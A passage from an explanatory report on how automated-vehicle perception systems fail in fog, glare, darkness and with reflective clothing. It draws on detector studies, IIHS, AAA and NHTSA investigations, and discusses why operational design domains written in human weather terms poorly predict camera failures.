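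A second experiment tested whether training on bad weather raises these limits. It used four detectors that a student racing team at Oxford Brookes University had built to find traffic cones around a track. The basic version averaged 83.9% over the seven effects. Training it further on synthetic bad weather and more pictures of orange cones raised the average to 89.6%. After two more rounds of training, one with more synthetic pictures and one with real bad weather, the average was slightly lower.

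The gains were uneven. Tolerance of sun flare rose from 65 to 92.5%, while tolerance of rain and darkness rose by only 2 to 5 points. In snow, the basic detector's tolerance was 72.4%, higher than that of any retrained version. Pettersen and Zhu see signs of diminishing returns and of forgetting, in which a network loses some of what it had learned as it learns something new. Because there was only one detector at each stage, declines of a point or two could be due to chance. Detecting cones on a racetrack is also a much narrower problem than detecting objects on a city street, and a detector whose tolerance is already 84% has little room to improve.

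### A stop sign in clear and bad weather

Factors other than bad weather can also make a detector fail late. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues used the CARLA simulator to model a car approaching a stop sign at 30 miles per hour (48 km/h). They tested five detectors trained on the COCO dataset: YOLOv8, YOLOv9, RT-DETR and two versions of DETR. They varied the cloud, rain, fog and position of the sun, and partly hid or altered the sign, in 972 scenes and then in 1,056 with more extreme conditions.

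To pass, the five detectors had to reach an average confidence of 0.75 while the car could still stop comfortably. The distance in metres is

stopping distance = s × r / 3.6 + s² / (250 × f)

where s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the grip of the road. With a reaction time of one second, the car needs about 26 m on dry asphalt (f = 0.75) and 51 m on wet asphalt (f = 0.25). Vassilev and colleagues applied the dry figure, 25.55 m, to every scene. A detector could therefore pass in heavy rain and still leave the car 25 m short of the room it needed.

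Many scenes caused no problems, and in clear weather with an unobstructed sign the detectors were confident well before the limit. Among the weather settings, fog and a low sun did the most harm. The table shows some of the failures the paper describes in detail.

| Weather | Sign | Confidence at 25.55 m | Reliably above 0.75 from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Partly hidden by an ambulance | About 0 | 13 m |
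| Clear | Altered colour, contrast and texture | 0.40 | 8 m |
| Rain at night | Partly hidden by an ambulance | About 0 | 12 m |
| Heaviest rain, fog, low sun | Partly hidden by a tree | 0.70 | 8 m |
| Thick fog, low sun | Altered colour, contrast and texture | 0.02 | 11–12 m |

At the stopping distance, the detectors were closer to passing in the heaviest rain than in either of the clear scenes. The scenes had different obstacles, so this doesn't mean that the storm was easier. But a rule that allowed driving in clear weather and not in storms would still have allowed two of these five failures. Rain at night made little difference to the sign behind the ambulance, because the detectors were already missing it in sunshine. Fog and low sun did lower the result for the altered sign, from 0.40 to 0.02.

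Confidence didn't always rise as the car came nearer. In clear weather, confidence in the altered sign began at about 0.65, fell to 0.15 at 32 m, rose to 0.70 and fell to 0.42 at 17 m. A braking system that followed such a signal might start to brake and then stop braking.

No people took the test, so it is uncertain how far these failures differ from human ones. An ambulance that hides most of a sign hides it from a driver too, although a driver may expect a stop sign at a junction. The altered sign is more likely to be hard only for the models. CARLA's pictures are not photorealistic, as Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge, and its weather is simplified. The paper does not give the share of scenes that failed in each kind of weather, so its examples show only that such failures occur.

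Two drives with a real car gave similar results. A person stood partly in front of a stop sign while a human driver approached it. At 25 miles per hour, the detectors' confidence stayed close to zero until the car was within its stopping distance of 19 m, and passed 0.75 only at about 13 m. At 10 miles per hour, their confidence was high from 28 m, fell from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 m, and recovered just before the car reached its stopping distance of 6 m.

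## Failures and limits of vehicles on tracks and roads

Reflective strips help drivers recognise a pedestrian at night, but two of three production cars tested did not brake at all for a dummy wearing them. A vehicle's performance depends on its brakes and driving software as well as its image model, so such tests measure machine difficulty less directly than a benchmark does. Vehicles also fail in glare, fog and darkness, where people struggle too.

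### Reflective clothing at night

In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester for IIHS. They drove the cars, all 2023 models, at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy crossing the road at night. The dummy wore black clothes, white clothes, a reflective running jacket with black trousers, or black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. The crossing was unlit, or lit to either 10 lux or the 20 lux that US federal guidance recommends.

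The table shows the percentage of its speed that each car, using low-beam headlamps, lost before reaching the dummy. A figure of 100 means that the car always stopped in time. Each figure averages only about four runs.

| Car and street lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CR-V, none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CR-V, 10 lux | 9 | 0 | 0 | 95 |
| CR-V, 20 lux | 39 | 0 | 0 | 62 |
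| CX-5, none | 30 | 53 | 0 | 38 |
| CX-5, 10 lux | 31 | 58 | 0 | 33 |
| CX-5, 20 lux | 84 | 62 | 0 | 32 |
| Forester, none | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Forester, 10 lux | 100 | 100 | 82 | 100 |
| Forester, 20 lux | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In the 167 runs, the CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of its own, the CX-5 in 88%, and the Forester only once. Strips on the dummy's clothes had the most consistent effect. Under 20 lux, the CX-5 slowed by 84% when the dummy wore plain black, but did not slow when the same clothes had strips.

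According to earlier experiments cited by Kidd and Spivey, the strips help people because drivers recognise the way a walking person's joints move. No drivers looked for the dummy in the IIHS test, so the contrast between people and cars is indirect. Kidd and Spivey also ran no statistical tests because they had so few cars. But chance is an unlikely explanation for the results, since two cars failed to respond to the strips under any lighting and both slowed for plain black clothing under street lights.

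The reflective jacket kept the CR-V from slowing at all, but it helped the CX-5 except under the brightest lighting. White clothes gave the CR-V its best results under street lights and made no difference without them.

Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems may have treated the strips as separate pieces instead of one human figure, though they did not test this. They also suspect that the standard test dummies, which IIHS dresses in black shirts and blue trousers, encourage manufacturers to design for a narrow range of appearances. The CR-V failed to slow for the reflective jacket or strips even though it had earned the second-best rating, "advanced", in the institute's night-time evaluation.

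More light usually helped, as it does for drivers. Without street lighting, switching from low to high beams increased the CR-V's speed reduction for the dummy in black from 0 to 40%, and the CX-5's from 30 to 68%. Kidd and Spivey report no evidence that extra street lighting made any system worse. However, the CR-V's speed reduction for the dummy in white fell from 95% at 10 lux to 62% at 20 lux, though one or two missed runs could account for that drop.

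Two of the three cars had radar as well as cameras. The Forester, which relies on a pair of forward cameras without radar, did best by far. In this test, radar was not needed for a good result and did not guarantee one.

### Road workers' clothing

IIHS put its strips on black clothes, but road workers usually wear them on bright yellow or orange. The American Automobile Association (AAA), a motoring organisation, tested clothing closer to theirs, a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material, made to the strictest US standard for such garments. In AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), four cars approached a crossing dummy at 40 km/h, by day and at night on an unlit track. The table shows in how many of five runs each car avoided the dummy.

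| Car | Day, ordinary clothes | Day, work clothes | Night, ordinary clothes | Night, work clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord (2024) | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Toyota Camry (2025) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu (2025) | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Tesla Model 3 (2025) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

At night, the four cars together avoided the dummy in 12 of 20 runs when it wore ordinary clothes and 13 when it wore work clothes. The clothing barely changed the total, but it affected individual cars. When the dummy wore work clothes, the Malibu did better and the Accord stopped responding altogether.

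The Accord braked in three of its five night runs with ordinary clothes. If the clothes had no effect, all three responses would fall in those five runs by chance about one time in twelve, so this result is weak evidence on its own. The CR-V, another Honda, never slowed for reflective clothing in the IIHS test, which makes the result more convincing.

The work clothes caused no problem in daylight. Reflective material returns light towards its source, so it shines in a car's headlamps at night but looks fairly ordinary by day. This is consistent with the bright reflections causing the problem rather than the yellow fabric, though AAA did not test the two separately.

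The Model 3 had a different fault. By day, it warned the driver in all five runs with the dummy in ordinary clothes, from about 25 m away, but it never braked. It slowed only because the test driver lifted off the accelerator, and it hit the dummy twice at about 26 km/h. The system had detected the dummy in time to warn the driver, so these collisions on a clear day were probably not failures of recognition.

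### Yellow clothing and the meaning of an edge case

Koopman's team tested a perception system that had trouble with people in bright yellow. Its training data apparently included no rain or construction zones, so it contained few raincoats or work vests. A network trained on such data may learn to treat anything yellow as a road sign.

Engineers often call an unusual situation like this an edge case. Koopman uses the term for anything the training data under-represent or leave out. An ice cream van in winter can be an edge case, but so can a work vest that people see every day. An edge case can also fall between two familiar situations. If the training data cover dry roads and wet roads, a road still damp after rain may resemble neither, although a driver would hardly notice the difference.

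Familiar objects can also form an unfamiliar combination. If a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, the car should stop and then go on. If a road worker is holding a stop sign on a pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign. A network may recognise the person, the pole and the sign and still get the situation wrong.

Under Koopman's definition, any mistake an automated vehicle makes without an equipment fault is an edge case. This definition is of limited use for predicting failures because an engineer can apply it only after the mistake. Counting examples in the training data does allow predictions, but only for properties that someone has thought to count.

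Adding the missing examples may not solve the problem either. Koopman cites a *Wired* article from March 2026 about a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's driverless cars to stop for school buses. A school bus with its stop sign out is easy for a human driver to see. Koopman suspects that systems in which one network learns the whole driving task are hard to correct once they have learned a bad behaviour.

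### Tesla's driver assistance in glare, fog and dust

Glare, fog and dust are hard for people too, and they are the focus of a US investigation of Tesla. The company's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system steers, brakes and accelerates using cameras alone, while a driver supervises. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, began the investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. By March 2026 it had identified nine such crashes, one of them fatal, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

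That month the agency opened an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million Tesla vehicles and had six more incidents to examine. It must take this step before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*.

The alleged defect is the software's failure to detect when glare or fog impairs the cameras, rather than the impairment itself. Tesla introduced a system for detecting poor visibility after it began removing radar from its cars in 2021. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system gave an alert only immediately before impact or not at all. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, in each of which FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

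Without an alert, a supervising driver can judge only by eye when to take over. This works if the conditions that look bad to the driver are also the ones in which the cameras fail. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a July letter to Tesla, the agency writes that the drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD. Low sun could easily cause such a mismatch, because a driver can lower a visor or move their head, while a fixed camera takes the full glare. There is no record of how well the drivers in the nine crashes could see, so the crashes do not prove that visibility was worse for the cameras than for them.

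The letter defines reduced visibility by its effect on the system. It covers things such as dust or a bright light that the car cannot clear and that keep the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. The agency notes that wipers may deal with ordinary rain, and headlamps with darkness. It asks Tesla for:

- the greatest distances at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare
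- the number of training and test examples that show fog, glare or airborne dust
- the poor-visibility conditions that the system cannot recognise
- any increase in missed detections that resulted from efforts to reduce false braking.

Answers to these questions would measure machine difficulty far better than a description of the weather would. Tesla had until 12 August to reply. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 questions, but not for those about detection distances and training examples. Tesla can ask the agency to keep its answers confidential.

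Tesla began developing an update to the system in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In 2024, Tesla also changed the alert for degraded performance from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its reasons and for any tests of whether drivers still respond to the alert.

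Tesla's public statements are much less cautious. When someone wrote on X that FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, replied that it "can operate in all conditions". In a post on the agency's list, Tesla said that FSD can drive in a whiteout. The agency has asked whether these statements match what the system can do.

### Grey animals at night

Tesla also runs a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, which stops at night. *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night* (Potter) reports that on 3 October 2026 Musk announced that the cars would run until 11 p.m. instead of 10 p.m. The service had run until midnight when it opened in June 2025. Musk said the main remaining problem was to avoid running over pets, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark".

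A grey kitten on a grey road has almost no contrast with its background, so it should be hard for both a driver and a camera to see. Musk's explanation therefore fits the idea that people and machines have difficulty with the same scenes, but no published test compares how often drivers and Tesla's cars miss such animals. The cars might well do worse, because the models that Cai and colleagues tested quickly lost sensitivity in dim pictures.

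Even if animals are as hard for the cameras to spot at night as they are for people, that alone does not explain why Tesla does not yet run its robotaxis after 11 p.m., since people drive at night despite missing some animals. Tesla's decision may reflect how the public would react to a robotaxi killing a pet as much as how often the cameras miss one.

### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

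Musk has long defended Tesla's use of cameras by arguing that people drive by sight, on roads built for sight, so cameras and a good enough network should be able to do the same. In 2019, he called lidar "a fool's errand". Tesla also claims in one post that its fleet covers half a million miles every three and a half minutes, and that FSD can therefore react safely to any strange situation, however rare.

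Tesla's answer to glare and darkness is what it calls direct photon counting. The company says this removes the loss of performance in glare, and Musk says it lets ordinary cameras see very well in the dark. Presumably the network receives the sensor's raw light readings instead of a processed picture, which could preserve faint differences that ordinary image processing rounds away. But this cannot remove the random variation in the light itself, and where glare has driven the sensor to its maximum reading, nothing behind the glare can be recovered. Potter thinks Musk's statement describes what the software might do under ideal conditions, not how the Austin cars perform now. NHTSA has asked for test results and a list of the cars that have the feature.

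The comparison with human drivers assumes that what is enough for the eye is enough for a camera. But the eye can move and adapt to the dark, and drivers recognise reflective strips that two cars failed to recognise. The argument from experience is stronger, because if failures come from gaps in the training data, more driving should fill some of them. Koopman doubts that it can fill enough. Even a lot of driving can miss rare situations, just as a million lottery tickets would probably not include a grand prize, and these situations are so varied that their combined risk stays high even when each one hardly ever happens. A company must also find the useful events in its recordings, and Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying crashes consistently.

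Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, argues that different sensors make up for one another's weaknesses. Its newest vehicles carry 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, according to Potter. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, says that the safety of camera-only systems "flattens out way too early" as they gain experience. According to Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025), combining sensors is especially helpful in bad weather, and heating elements and an automatic cleaning system keep the sensors clear.

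According to the same account, Waymo's cars already drive in rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures. To prepare for snow, the company had driven tens of thousands of miles in places such as upstate New York and Michigan's Upper Peninsula, and was also testing on closed tracks and in simulation. Its software distinguishes snow, slush, ice and bare road, and the car slows down when it detects poor grip. Snow and ice are problems of handling as much as of vision, because a driver may see an icy road clearly and still skid on it.

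Waymo's account shows that the company operates in fog and rain, but not how much either raises its error, because it gives no detection distances or crash rates for any kind of weather. Waymo also drove few miles in snow compared with the more than 100 million driverless miles it reports overall.

No published comparison settles the dispute, because Waymo's and Tesla's cars differ in their software, maps and supervision as well as their sensors. An internal paper titled "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla included in its first set of answers to NHTSA, might help. The agency considers it particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras alone, and has asked for the emails, tests and reports behind it. The title suggests that radar improves safety, but the paper's contents are not public.

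### What crash records add

Crash records cover far more driving than any track test. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS used them to compare cars with and without automatic emergency braking for pedestrians, in research summarised in RevZilla's *Reflective gear may confuse emergency braking driver aids*. The systems lowered the odds of hitting a pedestrian by 32% in daylight and by 33% under artificial light at dawn, dusk or night, but made no difference in unlit darkness.

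People and braking systems therefore both have trouble on unlit roads. This shared weakness is dangerous because emergency braking is meant to step in when the driver has missed someone. Nearly three quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes in the United States happen in darkness, according to Kidd and Spivey, so emergency braking is weakest where drivers most need it. The results under street lights also show that "night" is too broad a category for judging these systems.

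Cicchino's comparison covers cars with human drivers. Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, compared 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance with 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles. They matched crashes that shared certain circumstances so that other differences would stand out. They concluded that vehicles with automated driving were generally less likely to crash than human-driven ones in similar situations. But their odds of crashing were 5.25 times as high at dawn and dusk, and 1.98 times as high in turns.

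The figure for dawn and dusk is consistent with a problem with low sun, but it may also reflect when the vehicles drive. Suppose automated cars and human drivers have the same crash risk per mile at all hours. If automated cars do 20% of their driving at dawn and dusk and people do 5%, then 20% of the automated cars' crashes and 5% of people's crashes will happen at those times. The odds that a crash happens at dawn or dusk are then 20 to 80 for automated cars and 5 to 95 for people, a ratio of 4.75, even though both groups drive equally safely in that light. Separating risk from exposure requires the number of miles each group drove in each condition, which crash reports do not contain.

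A crash report also rarely shows whether the car failed to recognise something or recognised it and responded badly. If the dummy had been a pedestrian, the Model 3 that warned of it without braking would appear in the statistics as a collision in clear daylight, just like a car that had detected nothing. Investigators can sometimes tell the two apart from the vehicle's recordings, which is why NHTSA has asked Tesla for video and system data from each crash.

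Some of the worst crashes may be missing from a manufacturer's data. Senator Markey's office points out in a letter to NHTSA that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that reports it to Tesla, and that this has reportedly happened in several fatal cases. Published records can also be incomplete. In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson found three more fatal US crashes in which one of Tesla's systems was reported as engaged (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, 2026), but redactions in the federal files limit what the public can learn about them.

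Software also changes faster than crashes in rare weather accumulate. In AAA's 2019 tests, earlier versions of the same four models hit the dummy in all 16 night runs, while the newer cars avoided it in 12 of 20. In March 2026, NHTSA did not know which Teslas had the updated system for detecting poor visibility, so a crash rate for all 3.2 million vehicles would combine cars running the old software with cars running the new.

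## How the assumption of shared difficulty weakens an operational design domain

An operator has to decide where a vehicle may run long before there are enough crashes to learn from. The operational design domain (ODD) records that decision and describes the weather much as forecasters do. Most of these descriptions are neutral measurements, but the assumption of shared difficulty enters when someone sets a limit by eye or takes the absence of bad weather as a sign that the cameras will work.

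### Weather categories in PAS 1883 and ISO 34503

The British Standards Institution (BSI) published a standard vocabulary for ODDs, PAS 1883, in 2020. *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, by the vocabulary's technical author, Khastgir (2020), divides operating conditions into scenery, environmental conditions and moving things such as traffic. The vocabulary is meant for Level 3 systems, which drive themselves but may ask a person to take over, and Level 4 systems, which don't need a person to take over. The table shows how the vocabulary grades weather and light, and where human sight affects the grades.

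| Condition | Grades in PAS 1883 | Role of human sight |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | Millimetres per hour. Optional bands: light below 2.5, moderate 2.5–7.6, heavy 7.6–50, violent 50–100, cloudburst above 100 | None |
| Snow | Light if visibility is above 1 km, moderate from 0.5 to 1 km, heavy below 0.5 km | A person's view sets the grade |
| Fog | Visibility in metres, with no bands | The definition of visibility uses a human contrast threshold |
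| Daylight | Height and direction of the sun; day above 2,000 lux, night below 1 lux | None |
| Cloud | Clear, partly cloudy or overcast | None |
| Pedestrians' clothing | No category | – |

The rain bands are based on how much water falls. Their first two limits, 2.5 and 7.6 mm, are almost exactly 0.1 and 0.3 inches, so they probably come from weather observers' rain gauges rather than from tests of drivers or cameras. The heavy band is so wide that a model could work at one end and fail at the other. An ODD must also specify the time and area over which rain is averaged, because a car can encounter bursts far heavier than the average.

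Snow is the only weather the specification grades directly by human sight. Khastgir explains that a meaningful snowfall rate is hard to define, partly because snow is difficult to measure and partly because its effect may depend more on how fast it builds up on surfaces than on how fast it falls. A camera could therefore fail in snow graded as light if enough collects on its lens.

For fog and other airborne particles, Khastgir warns that visibility depends on human perception and so applies directly only to sensors that use the wavelengths people see. This rules out a simple visibility limit for radar. With an ordinary camera, how far away a model can recognise a pedestrian in fog also depends on the model's training. The warning doesn't cover training, and it seems to allow a simple visibility limit for these cameras.

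PAS 1883 became the basis of an international standard, ISO 34503, in 2023. BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025), the new version of PAS 1883, is a guide to applying ISO 34503. The international standard kept at least some of the rain bands from PAS 1883. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2022), a draft of the standard, defines light rain as less than 2.5 mm an hour, and a diagram of the taxonomy in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) includes the band from 2.5 to 7.6 mm.

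Neither standard sets a limit for rain or fog. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) argues that both standards are misnamed, because they classify the conditions a vehicle may meet rather than those a particular system can handle. The developer has to set the limits, and can base them on tests or on how bad the weather looks.

### An ODD from a London park

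Khastgir reproduces the ODD of the Capri project, which ran an off-road trial in Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park. The ODD allowed driving by day and night, in wind of up to 15 metres per second, rain of up to 10 millimetres per hour, and light or moderate snow. In snow, the vehicles could run as long as a person could see at least 500 metres.

*Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* distinguishes a permissive ODD, which allows everything it does not exclude, from a restrictive one, which allows only what it lists. The Capri ODD does not mention fog, so the Capri vehicles could run in thick fog only under a permissive reading. Either reading allows low sun, which comes under "day", and people in reflective clothing, who come under "vulnerable road users".

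This follows from a rule in both standards that an author who names a broad category must make sure the system copes with every subcategory listed under it. The rule guards against an author writing "rain" after testing only drizzle, but not against a weakness for which the standard has no subcategory, such as one related to a pedestrian's clothing. Authors can, however, add their own subcategories.

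People may also judge the conditions once the vehicle is on the road. An automated vehicle must compare its surroundings with its ODD as it drives, but according to ISO, a safety operator or dispatcher may do this instead during trials. If the ODD limits rainfall in millimetres per hour and the operator has no rain gauge, they have to judge by eye whether the rain is over the limit.

### The rules of 2026

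On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules take effect in January 2027, as The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports. One of the two legal texts will count as adopted unless countries object within six months, according to a United Nations notice (2026).

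According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's account of an earlier draft of the regulations, manufacturers have to describe the ODD, including weather and lighting. They also have to make a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* states that the rules rely more on the safety case, the company's safety management and monitoring of vehicles in use than on strict pass-or-fail tests. The quality of an ODD will therefore depend largely on what each manufacturer thinks to examine.

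A proposed addition to the guidance, which GlobalAutoRegs also lists, would clarify that a system must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". This is a sensible safety standard, and a car clearly fails to meet it if it misses a pedestrian any driver would see. But the standard does not show where a car will fail. A manufacturer that assumed it did might do little testing on roads that a competent driver finds easy.

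According to GlobalAutoRegs, China published a mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems on 30 July 2026, and it applies to new types of vehicle from July 2027. The European Union has had approval rules since 2022, under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*. A 2026 Commission amendment defines automated valet parking as a feature that works within an ODD.

### Triggering conditions

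ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, covers dangers that arise even though nothing in the vehicle has broken. Abrecht and colleagues describe the chain of causes it uses. A circumstance, called a triggering condition, sets off a weakness already in the system. The weak part then produces a wrong output, which may make the vehicle behave dangerously.

In one example, a car meets an unfamiliar road sign that means stop. The network was never trained on such signs, so it fails to recognise this one and the car may drive on. If the network mistakes the sign for another that also means stop, there is no danger. The reflective strips in the IIHS test also look like a triggering condition, though nobody has established which weakness they trigger.

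The definition of a triggering condition depends only on the system, so the condition does not have to be hard for people, but people draw up the lists. In *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020) point out that people naturally break a difficult scene down into lighting, objects and behaviour, while a network works with pixel values. The causes of a network's failures may therefore not be intuitive, and the researchers consider it hardly possible to identify in advance the rare situations that are critical for it. A team listing triggering conditions will soon think of fog, but may never think of reflective trousers.

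ISO 21448 partly allows for this. Manufacturers must show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and must keep looking for new risks once the vehicles are in use. An unforeseen weakness can still come to light, but perhaps only after it has caused a collision.

### Why an ODD cannot specify what a camera records

Even a very careful ODD omits most of what matters to a network. Abrecht and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two distributions. The ODD distribution describes how often a vehicle encounters things that people can name, such as rain, junctions and cyclists. The sensor data distribution describes how often a sensor records each possible pattern of pixels or laser points under those conditions. All the sensors on a car share one ODD, but each has its own data distribution, which the network has to handle.

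The data can change while the ODD stays the same. Abrecht and colleagues mention ageing sensors, different cameras and different image processing as examples. After a change of camera supplier, a network may receive quite different pixels on a clear afternoon, even though the weather category in the ODD is the same.

An ODD cannot list the pixel patterns because there are far too many. An ODD with 20 properties and five possible values for each has about 95 trillion combinations, already more than anyone could test. A grey picture of only 10 by 10 pixels, with 256 brightness levels, has about 10²⁴¹ possible versions. Most of them look like static, but a real camera records millions of pixels, and the possible images that show a street are still too numerous to describe one by one.

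Adding more categories helps only if somebody knows which to add. Abrecht and colleagues think it practically impossible to find every relevant property of the world. An author can add low sun to an ODD once somebody notices that it causes errors. Until then, pictures with low sun are classed as "clear", and errors on them are included in the clear-weather average.

*Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2018) lists seven sources of uncertainty in what a vehicle perceives. One is the scene itself, since distance, darkness, clutter and obstruction limit what an observer can make out. Weather categories describe this source fairly well, and it affects people too. Other sources include what the model learned in training and how well its training scenes match the scenes it is used in. An operational design domain (ODD) describes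 neither, so two cars with identical ODDs can differ greatly in which clear scenes they get wrong.

Abrecht and colleagues still consider the ODD useful as a plan for collecting data. If a company records on real roads under all the listed conditions, it will also capture many details that nobody thought to list. Willers and colleagues add a second step, in which engineers search the recorded data for gaps that the written description missed.

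### Three errors in setting limits by eye

A visibility limit based on human sight can exclude conditions that the model handles. Suppose an operator forbids driving when visibility is below 100 m. When visibility is exactly 100 m, a pedestrian 26 m away, about the stopping distance from 48 km/h on a dry road, keeps nearly half of their contrast. At 51 m, the stopping distance on a wet road, they keep about 22%. Some models can recognise a pedestrian at those contrasts and others can't, but the 100 m limit does not distinguish between them. In the recordings from northern Europe, the SAMFusion detector found pedestrians within 30 m slightly better in fog than by day, though the scenes differed.

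Such an exclusion also tends to last, because vehicles that never run in fog take no pictures of it. The company then has fewer pictures with which to improve the model or show that the limit was too strict.

A limit based on how well people can see can also admit conditions that the model handles badly. PAS 1883 classes the sky as clear when no cloud could hide the sun, which is also when the sun can shine straight into a lens. The specification lists the sun's height and direction, so someone defining the domain can restrict both, but they have no reason to check whether the camera needs such a limit if they think of a sunny evening as good driving weather.

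The third error is to test too little in clear weather. Under the ISO draft, the ODD is a main source of test scenarios, so the categories people chose to describe weather also influence where testing effort goes. If a team runs 100 tests in each of the five rain bands and 100 in clear weather, five sixths of its tests take place in rain. That much testing in rain may be justified, but the vehicle will do most of its driving in clear weather, and 100 tests can cover only a few of the situations that occur there.

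### An invented example

The following invented figures show how the three errors combine. A vehicle meets pedestrians in four kinds of conditions, and its detector misses a certain share of the pedestrians in each.

| Condition | Share of encounters | Miss rate | Misses per 100,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, clear weather | 90% | 0.1% | 90 |
| Fog | 2% | 0.5% | 10 |
| Low sun | 5% | 2% | 100 |
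| Reflective clothing, clear weather | 3% | 4% | 120 |
| All | 100% | 0.32% | 320 |

The detector misses five times as many pedestrians in fog as in ordinary clear weather, so anyone who judges fog to be harder is right. But fog is rare and the miss rate is still low, so it causes only 10 of the 320 misses. If the operator excludes it, 310 misses remain in 98,000 encounters:

310 / 98,000 = 0.316%

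Excluding fog has hardly changed the miss rate. Excluding low sun instead would leave 220 misses in 95,000 encounters, or 0.232%, which is more than a quarter lower than before. An operator who excluded fog but allowed low sun would give up some service for almost no gain in safety, and would still drive in a condition that causes ten times as many misses as fog.

Reflective clothing causes the most misses, but a summary with one line for each kind of weather would omit its 4% miss rate. The two clear-weather groups together have 210 misses in 93,000 encounters, or 0.226%, so clear weather would appear to be the safest condition, less than half as risky as fog.

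More testing in clear weather would reveal the problem only if testers recorded what pedestrians wore. Among 1,000 clear-weather encounters, about 32 would involve reflective clothing. The detector would have a 27% chance of missing none of those 32, and the whole test would produce only about two misses, too few to show a pattern. A test with 300 pedestrians in reflective clothing would produce about 12 misses.

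The clear-weather average also depends on where the vehicle drives. Suppose the operator moves it to a district with many roadworks, where 30% of the pedestrians it meets in clear weather wear reflective clothing. The clear-weather miss rate rises from 0.226% to 1.27%, although neither the detector nor the weather has changed. If the ODD allows roadworks, the move does not require a new ODD.

Excluding fog would be the right decision if the detector missed 20% of pedestrians in it, because the overall miss rate would then be 0.71% and the exclusion would more than halve it. People cannot tell from how fog looks whether a detector misses 0.5% or 20% of the pedestrians in it.

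### Why ODDs use human terms

There are still good reasons to write an ODD in ordinary language. A dispatcher deciding in the morning whether to send out a vehicle has a weather forecast but no access to the network's training data. For this reason, the ISO draft requires an ODD to be understandable to the driver or dispatcher. It also asks for objective boundaries so that people don't interpret them differently. A limit based on pixel statistics would be objective, but a dispatcher couldn't use it.

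A common language also lets organisations deal with one another. The ISO draft gives the example of a city council that writes an ODD to buy a transport service. The council can ask for shuttles that run in moderate rain, and several companies with different sensors can respond. An ODD defined by pixel distributions would not allow this, because each company's cameras produce different ones. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) describes ODD categories as a "shared vocabulary", and uses vision-language models to describe driving scenes in terms based on ISO 34503. If this works reliably, a car could check whether it is still within limits written in words. The check could identify fog, but it would not show whether the car's pedestrian detector was working in it.

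Khastgir notes that weather can also impair every other function of an automated vehicle, including planning, control and communication. Rain lengthens braking distances however well the car recognises objects, which is why PAS 1883 gives the example of a vehicle that may drive at 70 miles per hour in dry weather but only 40 in rain. Fog also affects other drivers, so a lorry can still hit the car from behind even if the car recognises everything correctly and stops in time.

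Excluding fog also usually rules out little driving. It removes 2% of encounters in the invented example, and thick fog is far rarer than that in North America, according to the estimate that Bijelic and colleagues cite. When nobody has tested a model in fog, keeping the vehicle parked is clearly the right choice.

Excluding fog from an ODD does more harm when the fog forms during a trip. A car that reaches the edge of its ODD has to stop somewhere safe or hand control to a person. A car stopped in fog is an obstacle that other drivers may not see, and a person who takes over has to drive in conditions that are hard for people. If the model handles fog better than that person would, handing over control makes the trip more dangerous.

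### Which criticisms survive

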